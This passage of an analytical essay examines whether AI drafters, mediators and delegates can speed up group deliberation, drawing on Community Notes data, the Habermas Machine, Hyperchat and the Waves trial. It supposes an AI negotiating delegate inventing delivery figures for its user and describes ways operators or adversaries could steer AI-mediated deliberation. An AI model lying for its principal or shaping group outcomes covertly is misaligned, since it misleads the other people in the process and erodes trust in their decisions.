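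A rule also needs a condition that outsiders can check. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, simulated agents that sometimes had a reason to file false reports. Inspecting 10 per cent of the reports raised the group's accuracy from 26.5 to 53.5 per cent when inspectors could recognise false reports. When they couldn't, even the harshest penalties made no difference. The second result follows directly from how Han built the simulation, but it applies to any rule whose condition only the regulated company can observe.

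A standing panel would save the time spent on recruitment. If 100 randomly chosen people served for two years and could meet at short notice, they might answer a question in four weeks. In that time, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow by 17 per cent if it doubled every four months. However, lobbyists would have two years to find out who the members are and befriend them. The panel could also handle only about a dozen questions a year, so whoever chose them would have a lot of power.

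Some judgements go out of date slowly because they concern values. Whether a person who loses a disability benefit should be able to appeal to a human doesn't depend on whether AI can do four-hour or 19-hour tasks, so an assembly could spend nine months on that question and its answer would still be current. But what the answer requires in practice depends on facts. If the officials who hear appeals end up like the busy code reviewers and approve most of the AI's decisions without comment, the right to a human hearing may give people little protection. A later panel would have to check whether the rule still does what the assembly wanted.

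Trivedi and colleagues also argue that arrangements work only while the people affected accept them, and that people resist or withdraw when a decision bypasses public deliberation. If so, a judgement that arrives after a company has acted could still drive away customers or lead to a new law, so companies have a reason to listen to late judgements. The paper doesn't show how often such resistance succeeds.

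### Slowing development down

Slowing AI development would also give people time. Infobae notes that Anthropic's chief executive called for this before METR published its findings.

If the doubling time for task length is at least as long as a deliberation, the length of the tasks AI systems can complete will no more than double before the deliberation ends. For a nine-month assembly, progress would have to slow from a doubling every four months to one every nine. Alternatively, the assembly could finish in four months, or a somewhat shorter assembly could be combined with a smaller slowdown. A company could also keep its general pace and delay one decision until the assembly had reported.

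The main objection to slowing down is competition. If every company would accept a slower pace as long as the others did, but each gains by going faster while the rest hold back, they have a conflict of aims. One company's announcement that it will slow down won't change what the others want. They would need a way to verify compliance, and competition makes that harder too. For example, Anthropic justified removing evidence from METR's report by saying the evidence could speed up other developers.

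It is also unclear what a company would have to slow down. If METR is right that Anthropic's use of its own models causes most of the speed-up, releasing models less often wouldn't be enough, because the company could keep using unreleased ones for research. An agreement would then have to cover internal research, which outsiders can't normally see.

People who doubt that AI is advancing so quickly object to a slowdown for a different reason. If Naam is right about the gap between benchmarks and real work, a slowdown would delay useful products to guard against rapid change that isn't happening. Supporters can reply that even AISI's older, slower estimate is too fast for a nine-month assembly. But a slowdown wouldn't help the public much unless somebody used the extra months to consult them. Companies could spend all of that time on their own safety research, which might be valuable but wouldn't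 give anyone else a say.

### Can stronger models fix coordination?

More capable AI might save groups some of the time they lose when members duplicate work or miss what others know. Researchers have tested this idea mainly on groups made up entirely of AI agents.

Han compared the effects of better models and better rules. In one puzzle with 12 possible answers, 16 clue cards were divided among several agents, and no agent could solve it from its own cards alone. The agents copied their clues into a shared table, and under the rules each entry was checked against the original card.

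| Share of decisive clues that reached the table | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 36% | 26% |
| 76% | 96% |
| 100% | 100% |

A group using a small model with the full table beat a much larger model without the table by 58 percentage points, although both made the same number of model calls. The larger model could reason better, but it was missing some of the clues. A transport committee has the same problem if it never hears from Tomas about school mornings.

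Han also tested whether stronger models could do without the rules, using three other tasks that included keeping track of updated records and working out which source to believe. The rules made no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reconstruct what it needed from the raw material. They helped DeepSeek V3.2 a great deal and Gemini 2.5 Pro less. The tasks were artificial and each comparison used only ten pairs of runs, but the results suggest that a strong model doesn't need rules for organising information as long as it has the information.

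Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and form of organisation to find out when a group of agents does better than a single one. Groups and single agents had similar computing budgets. On financial analysis, a single agent averaged 35 per cent and a group with a coordinator averaged 63 per cent, because its agents could research different sources at the same time. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, a single agent averaged 57 per cent and a group of independent agents averaged 17 per cent. One agent could look up a recipe, move the ingredients and make the object. Groups split this into separate jobs, such as checking an inventory that everyone could already see, and used up their budget on messages.

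Stronger models generally did better however the agents were organised, but the advantage of a group shrank as the single agent improved. Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate that extra agents make results worse once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. This is only a tendency. On a set of office tasks, a single agent averaged 63 per cent, and agents that discussed the work among themselves still did slightly better, at 66. Their statistical model explains only 37 per cent of the variation in results, and the newest models they tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the strongest, so the threshold may have moved. The finding still suggests that better models can reduce coordination failures by making the group unnecessary, without making its members any better at working together.

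When agents compete for a resource, making them more sophisticated can worsen the outcome for the group. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven agents repeatedly decide whether to use a shared resource, such as a charging station, without knowing how many it could serve. When there was room for most of them, agents that used different models and learned from experience almost never overloaded it. When there was room for fewer than half, they overloaded it more often than simple agents that chose at random. When there was room for only one, the most sophisticated agents, which also formed factions, overloaded it 91.5 per cent of the time.

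The comparison is less damaging to intelligence than it sounds, because the simple agents in effect started with information that the others lacked. Johnson set their probability of trying to match the available room. With one place for seven agents, each tried with a probability of one in seven, so two or more would try at once in only 26 per cent of rounds. The experiment could equally support telling everyone how much room there is. The models were also tiny by current standards. Johnson cites a test by Mori and colleagues in which larger commercial models did worse than smaller ones in the same game, but gives no figures from it.

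Trivedi and colleagues give a general reason why more capable AI might not help. They imagine rival AI systems that make false restaurant bookings to secure tables for their users, while the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Each system does its job well, but diners find fully booked restaurants with empty tables. The problem arises because each booking system tries to get tables for its own users, and a smarter one would do that more effectively. Since the systems' aims conflict, the remedy is an enforceable rule against false bookings.

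### From AI groups to mixed groups

Nobody, human or AI, can use information that doesn't reach them, so this result is the most likely to apply to people as well. Claude's success without rules is less likely to apply, because Han gave the model everything it needed in writing. In a city or a company, much of what matters is unwritten, and the people who know it may not mention it unless asked.

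The language models in Han's study were also unusually honest. When they played agents with a reason to misreport, they told the truth in all 2,400 decisions, and only the simulated agents lied. A public consultation can't count on such honesty, and it can't always impose the rules that helped Han's groups. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that an organisation can govern all the agents in its own system, but loses that control once they deal with agents belonging to others. Residents and companies bring their own assistants to a consultation, and the city doesn't control them.

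The 45 per cent threshold shouldn't be applied to people, whose mistakes and costs differ from those of AI agents. The direction of the result does match the finding that human–AI combinations tend to underperform when the AI is the stronger partner. But a city consulting its residents can't remove them the way an engineer can remove extra agents, because hearing from residents is the purpose of the consultation.

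Kim, Gu and colleagues could give a group and a single agent equal resources because both ran on computing power. In a group that combines humans and AI, the scarcest resource is often people's attention. Even if a better model removed every clash between the agents that draft proposals, the same few human reviewers might still have three times as much to read.

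## Saving time with AI drafters, mediators and delegates

The last premise of the pessimistic argument was that a group cannot save time without giving up either human judgement or resistance to manipulation. Whether that is true may differ between AI drafters, mediators and delegates. For each design, the relevant questions are what gets faster, which judgements people still make, and what an adversary can do that was impossible before.

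### AI writes the notes and people rate them

Community Notes is a large test of AI drafting. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed that both AI and people should write notes but only people should rate them. They argue that readers trust a note because raters with different views approved it, regardless of who wrote it. The bridging algorithm would still decide which notes appear. The ratings could also train the AI by rewarding it for notes that a model predicts people with different viewpoints will like.

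However, raters' approval is only a stand-in for accuracy. Li and colleagues, three of whom worked on Community Notes at X, warn that a model trained to please raters may learn to write convincing but false notes. Many raters might not notice, since people in the persuasion experiments described earlier could barely tell when the other side was making things up.

X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes in September 2025. Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own from November 2025 to January 2026 and describe it in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. One model searched for evidence, and another decided whether a post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. The system submitted 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same set of posts, but only 814 posts received both AI and human notes.

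More than 42,000 people rated these notes on the usual scale from 0 to 1. If f is a rater's viewpoint, negative on the left and positive on the right, the model that Li and Bakker fitted to the ratings gives AI notes an advantage of

0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f².

Raters in the centre therefore rated AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones. The advantage falls to zero at about −1.0 on the left and 0.55 on the right, so under the model, strongly right-leaning raters preferred human notes. When Li and Bakker divided raters into three groups instead, the advantage was about 0.10 in the centre and on the left but only 0.01 on the right. They report that raters across the political spectrum preferred AI notes, which is true of the group averages but doesn't show how small the advantage was on the right.

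People who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post usually had no preference. Of 21,978 such comparisons, 71 per cent were ties, 15.8 per cent favoured the AI note, and 13.2 per cent favoured the human note.

### Which notes does X display?

Two other studies cover many AI writers at once. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the think tank R Street, analyses 423,915 notes from seven months, including 31,464 by 24 AI accounts. R Street uses the results to argue against European-style content rules and state AI laws. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) gives comparable figures for a later period. The table shows the share of notes that raters found helpful enough to display.

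| Study | Period | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker (one AI writer) | November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| R Street (24 AI writers) | September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues | February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |

R Street's comparison is biased in favour of the AI writers. Nearly 18 per cent of the human notes argued that a post was not misleading. X doesn't display such notes, and AI writers can't submit them. If R Street counted none of them as helpful, leaving them out would raise the share of human notes counted as helpful to about 10.8 per cent. AI writers also choose from posts that users have already questioned, whereas people can write about any post. On the posts that Li and Bakker's system chose, human notes succeeded at twice the average rate that R Street found for people.

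Li and Bakker's raw figures make AI look worse than it was, because its notes usually arrived later and received fewer ratings (a median of 22, compared with 51). When they recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes scored slightly higher than human notes (0.21 compared with 0.18). The difference in how many notes passed the threshold could be due to chance. Their system seems to have been about as good as the human writers, or slightly better.

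Neither study independently checked whether the notes were true. People who rated a note less than fully helpful were about equally likely to call it incorrect whether an AI or a human had written it. They were more likely to say that an AI note wasn't needed (37 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for human notes), often because it had corrected a joke or an opinion.

### What AI drafting speeds up

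In R Street's data, raters took a median of 6.0 hours to reach a verdict on an AI note and 6.3 hours on a human one, a difference that could be due to chance. An AI drafter can therefore save time mainly before it submits the note. Suppose a person takes three hours to find a post and write a note, and raters take another six. Even an AI that did the person's part instantly would only cut the total wait from nine hours to six.

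Early AI writers didn't always save even those three hours. X gave Li and Bakker's system posts only after enough users had flagged them, and on posts with both human and AI notes, 66 per cent of the human notes came first. This changed when X built its own system, the Community Writer. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that in June 2026, the Community Writer was first on 60 per cent of the posts that also had a note from another writer, not counting notes it later deleted.

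AI drafting has also increased coverage. Miller and colleagues, all of whom work on Community Notes, report that X displayed 86 per cent more notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier. Of the posts with a displayed note in June, 42 per cent had notes only from AI and 30 per cent only from people, so AI and people largely covered different posts.

The watchdog NewsGuard found no Community Note on 93.1 per cent of the false claims it identified about the 2026 midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*. Writing more notes may not help much, because people on both sides have to approve them. Agents of Influence's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, an account by someone who approves each of her bot's drafts before submission, warns that raters might not approve an accurate, neutral correction.

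### What software decides before people vote

People decide which notes appear, but the Community Writer decides which of its notes they get to consider. These figures cover 28 days in the largest of the four lists of posts that X offers to AI writers:

| Stage | Posts remaining |
|---|---|
| Users' behaviour suggests that a post may be misleading | 682,889 |
| A model predicts that a note could succeed | 116,649 |
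| The AI drafts a note | 76,787 |
| Other models approve the note for submission | 8,981 |
| Human raters find it helpful | 946 |

Users put posts on the list by asking about them. Software then made every decision except the final one, which people made. The first filter removed 83 per cent of the posts, including about a quarter of those that displayed a human-written note. Some of the removed posts reach the AI again through shorter lists if more users ask about them.

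If the AI submits a bad note, raters lose a few minutes and can reject it. But if it wrongly holds back a good one, raters never see the mistake, and the post goes uncorrected unless a person writes a note.

### Do human raters become the limit?

R Street concludes that raters' attention limits the whole system. It counts 7,040 AI notes that had too few ratings for a verdict, and estimates that 6,193 of them would have succeeded with enough ratings. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that neglected notes are as good as those that raters chose to look at.

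The number of ratings is less of a problem than how people distribute them. According to Miller and colleagues, a note effectively needs at least ten ratings to succeed. Ten for each of the 7,040 notes would be about 70,000 ratings, or 0.2 per cent of the 33.6 million in R Street's data, where the average note had 79. Many notes would need more than ten, and from people who usually disagree, but moving some attention away from popular posts could still help a lot.

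R Street recommends that raters first be shown notes by writers with good records. This would save time, but it would give an adversary a reason to build a good record with harmless notes and then use the extra attention for a misleading one.

In June, the Community Writer already needed about a quarter as many ratings per displayed note as all other writers combined. It produced 52 per cent of displayed notes with 22 per cent of all ratings. This is partly because, while ratings are still arriving, a model deletes notes that it predicts will fail. The model normally requires five ratings but can act on three if its confidence is high.

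The deletion model may let an adversary suppress an accurate note without outvoting its supporters. A few accounts on both sides that quickly vote against the note could, in principle, cause the system to delete it before most raters see it.

X's limits on AI writers could make such voting more damaging. A writer's daily allowance depends on its hit rate:

(helpful notes − unhelpful notes) / all notes counted.

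Suppose that 25 of a writer's 100 recent notes are helpful, 5 are unhelpful and 70 are undecided. Its rate is 20 per cent, which allows 500 notes a day. If hostile raters push five helpful notes back to undecided and five undecided ones to unhelpful, the rate falls to 10 per cent, which allows only 50. X's rules for sudden drops in quality may soften this effect. A prolific writer is also harder to attack, because an adversary would have to change the verdicts on hundreds of notes.

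### One company and fewer volunteers

A company that writes many of the notes has more influence than any volunteer. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 per cent of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. It describes the people behind such accounts as hobbyists and researchers, but by June X's own system was writing more than half of the notes, according to Miller and colleagues' figures.

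X therefore sets the rules for AI writers, runs the scoring system and writes most of the displayed notes. It can't make raters approve a note, but it can influence which posts go without one. NewsGuard found that Elon Musk, who owns X, had made at least four false claims about the midterms, none of which carried a note. This doesn't show that the Community Writer avoids his posts. X has published the system's code and prompts, which makes it easier for outsiders to look for such a bias.

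Independent human writers provide a check on these omissions, but a smaller share of new writers are staying. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025), with data to June 2026, found that 40 per cent of writers who started in the second half of 2023 were still contributing a year later, compared with 31 per cent of those who started in the second half of 2024. R Street found that people still wrote a fairly steady 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month until early 2026, because newcomers replaced many of those who left.

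AI can't have caused all of this decline, because much of it happened before X admitted AI writers. Low publication rates may discourage people from writing notes, but the evidence is weak. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared first-time writers whose notes scored just above or just below the threshold for display. They estimated that having the first note displayed raised the chance of writing another by 9.6 percentage points, with an interval from −3.3 to 23.5.

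AI drafting could also reduce the number of people who rate notes. R Street points out that the only meaningful reward for rating is eventually earning the right to write notes. If AI usually writes the note first, people may value that right less.

### Drafting and revising together

X has also tried a slower form of drafting that gives people more influence over the text. In a collaborative note, the AI writes a draft, people rate it and suggest changes, and the AI revises it. De and colleagues examined all 19,146 versions of these notes, on 10,600 posts, up to May 2026. Later versions generally scored higher than the first, but only 1.8 per cent of the notes reached helpful status.

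A lack of raters explains much of this. Collaborative notes had a median of five raters across all their versions, half the number a note effectively needs. Ratings don't carry over between versions, and only 41 per cent of the people who rated the first version rated the second. Collaborative notes did reach posts that others missed, since 76.5 per cent of the posts they were attached to had no other note.

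The AI also decided which suggestions to use, adopting 38 per cent of those that criticised a source but only 1 per cent of those that expressed a moral or personal value. That may be the right policy for a factual correction, but in the consultation about the shopping street it would remove much of what the city needs to hear, such as a resident's view that quiet matters more than trade.

### How a mediator drafts a group statement

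The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024, is a mediator designed to find statements that people with different opinions can accept. It works as follows:

1. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts several possible group statements.
3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
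4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects a draft.
5. The members read the selected statement and write criticisms.
6. The system uses the opinions and criticisms to draft and select a revised statement, and the members judge the result.

The system saves people the time of drafting text and negotiating its wording. People still state their opinions, object to the draft and judge the final statement. The system's predictions replace a vote on every draft, which would take each member much longer.

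Suppose five residents are discussing three drafts about the shopping street. Draft A would close it all day on Saturdays, draft B would close it every day after 11 a.m., and draft C would keep it open. The model predicts these rankings:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | A | B | C |
| Two | C | B | A |
| One | B | A | C |

B has the fewest first choices, but it beats both A and C by three to two, so a rule that compares the drafts in pairs selects B, the compromise. But if whoever runs the mediator removes B from the list, A beats C by three to two and wins. The residents can still criticise A, but they may never consider B unless somebody thinks of it.

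The operator can thus change the result by choosing which drafts to include, without altering any votes. A biased summary has the same effect, and it is harder to notice when 2,000 people contribute, because each person knows only their own comment. The city could publish every draft and let residents add their own, so that nobody could quietly remove an option.

A group could also ask a random sample of contributors whether the AI's summary includes their main point. If 5 per cent of contributors made an objection that the summary leaves out, a sample of 50 has a 92 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If 2 per cent made it, a sample of 150 has a 95 per cent chance. Each person reads only one summary, which takes a few minutes. This check saves time without leaving the judgement to the AI, provided the contributors in the sample are real people.

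### The Waves trial in Camden

Software can also help people deliberate without writing their conclusions for them. Waves, a €1 million trial run by the think tank Demos and its partners, began in the London borough of Camden. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* gave interim impressions in January 2026. By then, more than 1,200 residents had said what would matter most to them if they or a loved one needed social care. Then 41 of them, randomly selected to reflect the borough's population, discussed the subject in three online sessions. Their ideas went back to the wider public for comment, and the 41 were due to meet again to reach final conclusions.

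Part of the discussion took place in small groups with a trained facilitator, and in other parts people ran the conversation themselves while the software prompted anyone who hadn't spoken. Across the sessions, 83 to 93 per cent of participants agreed that they could share their opinions in the groups without a facilitator. But some groups sat in silence, and several participants thought that 10 to 15 minutes was too long.

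Demos didn't report a comparable percentage for the groups with facilitators, so the figures don't show whether the software was as good. Demos says "the jury's still out" on going without facilitators. Doing so could save a lot of staff in large exercises. With one facilitator per group of five, 41 people need about eight facilitators and 1,200 people would need 240. The discussions themselves take just as long either way.

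Random selection makes the group of 41 difficult to infiltrate, but unless the organisers check who is taking part in the open stages, someone could pose as many residents and influence which priorities the group discusses.

### Hyperchat and messages between groups

Hyperchat links small groups while they are still talking. An AI agent in each group passes important points to the agents in other groups. Those agents then present the points as a member of the conversation would. Tom's Hardware Italia describes a test in which Unanimous AI, the company that sells the technology, divided 110 people into 24 groups and asked them which Super Bowl advertisement had been the most effective. They discussed 54 advertisements and reached an answer in ten minutes.

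The time saving is plausible. If 110 people shared one ten-minute conversation, each could speak for about five seconds, while in these groups each had about two minutes. But the question had no correct answer to check the result against, and the article doesn't compare the result with a simple vote. It also mentions research in which groups using Hyperchat scored in the 97th percentile for intelligence and groups of 75 felt more productive and better heard. These are the vendor's claims, and the article gives too little detail to judge them.

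The agents also make the groups less independent. If the messages created a correlation of 0.2 between the groups' errors, the 24 groups would count as only about four independent ones. That loss of independence might be acceptable if the messages carried useful facts, for example when only one group knows about the school mornings.

An adversary who controlled the agents could tell every group that the others were starting to adopt the same view. This would be synthetic consensus without any fake participants, and people in one group couldn't hear the others to check. If each message linked to the conversation it came from, they could check, but they would have to interrupt their discussion to do so.

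### AI that votes or negotiates for people

A delegate could save the most time, because the person it represents doesn't have to take part. R Street proposes something similar for Community Notes. AI raters would be trained on people's past ratings to represent different political perspectives. They would assess notes first and help decide which ones people see. The proposal would label their ratings and give them less weight than human ratings.

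This would relieve the raters but weaken the bridging algorithm's protection, because one company could then control the supposed opponents whose agreement counts as evidence. An attacker with false accounts on both sides tries to gain the same control. Li and colleagues prefer to help human raters decide, for example by having one AI criticise a note and another defend it while a person judges the argument.

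A high rate of agreement between delegates and the people they represent doesn't guarantee the right result. Suppose that 54 per cent of 2,000 residents support the street closure, and that their delegates vote for them:

| | Supporters' votes wrong | Opponents' votes wrong | Votes correct overall | Measured support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegates A | 15% | 15% | 85% | 52.8% |
| Delegates B | 15% | 3% | 90.5% | 47.3% |

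The second set is more accurate but reverses the decision because most of its mistakes are in the same direction. A city testing delegates would therefore have to measure their average accuracy and also compare their errors on each side. If all the delegates ran on one model, a small bias in it could affect thousands of votes, and an adversary could manipulate the vote by changing that model, without creating any false residents.

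It also matters which of a person's views the delegate should match. A resident who opposes the closure on Monday may support it after hearing about the 11 a.m. compromise, but a delegate trained on her earlier statements would still vote against it. The delegate could instead predict how she would change her mind, but then the prediction would replace her own deliberation, and she might not recognise the result as her own.

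Negotiation adds a temptation to be dishonest. Suppose a shopkeeper tells his AI delegate to get the best delivery hours it can, and the delegate claims that he receives 20 deliveries a day when he receives eight. He benefits from a lie he neither told nor requested, and he can avoid learning about it by not reading the transcript. If many residents used delegates this way, the city would be negotiating based on false information.

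The city could require each person to approve the factual claims made in their name. This would use up some of the time saved, but it would make the shopkeeper responsible for the claim about 20 deliveries. Random checks against delivery records would also help, since approval alone doesn't stop someone who is willing to lie.

### Matching the design to the decision

Community Notes is evidence that a group can work faster without losing its judgement. AI drafting increased the number of displayed corrections, while people kept the power to approve them and the scoring rule still required support from both sides. This supports using AI drafters for frequent decisions that people can reverse, such as which corrections to display or which wording to put to a committee. The drafter shouldn't be the only source of proposals, because people could then approve only what it had drafted.

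A public consultation has more reason to use AI mediators, because someone has to combine thousands of comments. The city could use a mediator to sort arguments and suggest compromises, as long as residents can inspect the drafts and a random sample of them checks the summary. Waves supports further trials of discussions without facilitators, but it doesn't yet support replacing facilitators where quieter members might go unheard. The vendor's test of Hyperchat shows that it can collect and rank ideas quickly. That is useful for brainstorming, but it isn't enough to justify a binding decision.

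Delegates are best suited to choices where a mistake does little harm and the person can correct it, such as finding a meeting time or proposing delivery hours for a shopkeeper to confirm. On a choice that can't be undone, such as whether a company may publish a model's weights, people should cast the votes themselves, even if AI has helped them prepare.
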